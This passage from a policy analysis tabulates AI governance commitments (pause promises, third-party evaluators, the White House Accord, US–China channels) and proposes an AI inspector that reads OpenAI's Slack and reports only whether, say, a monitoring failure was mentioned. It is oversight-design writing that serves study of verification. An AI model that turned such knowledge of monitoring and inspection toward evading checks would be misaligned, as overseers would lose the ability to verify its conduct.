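| Anthropic's former promise to pause | Mainly Anthropic | No fixed penalty; Anthropic withdrew the promise | Only indirectly, by limiting development |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | METR and others | Public criticism | No |
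| Evaluators at OpenAI | Four organisations, each with a narrow task | Public criticism | No |
| White House Accord | Auditors or evaluators | No legal penalty | No |
| OpenAI's training pause | OpenAI | No penalty | Briefly, as a side effect |
| US–China incident channel | No announced verifier | No announced penalty | No |
| Trump–Xi understanding | No announced verifier | No announced penalty | Yes, at least for launching major military operations |

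None of these arrangements, as announced, uses an AI system as an inspector or mediator between rivals. AI already does some related work inside the companies. OpenAI's agents searched for holes in the company's defences, and Anthropic's models rated how much research Claude led. In both cases the AI belonged to the company and reported to it, so a rival would have no particular reason to believe the results.

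OpenAI's Slack messages would be a good place to try an AI inspector. Evaluators want to know what employees say there, while OpenAI wants to protect its trade secrets. An inspector like the one Forethought describes could read the messages and report only whether, for example, anyone had mentioned a monitoring failure. OpenAI would have to let the evaluators help choose the inspector and let them confirm that it had received every channel.
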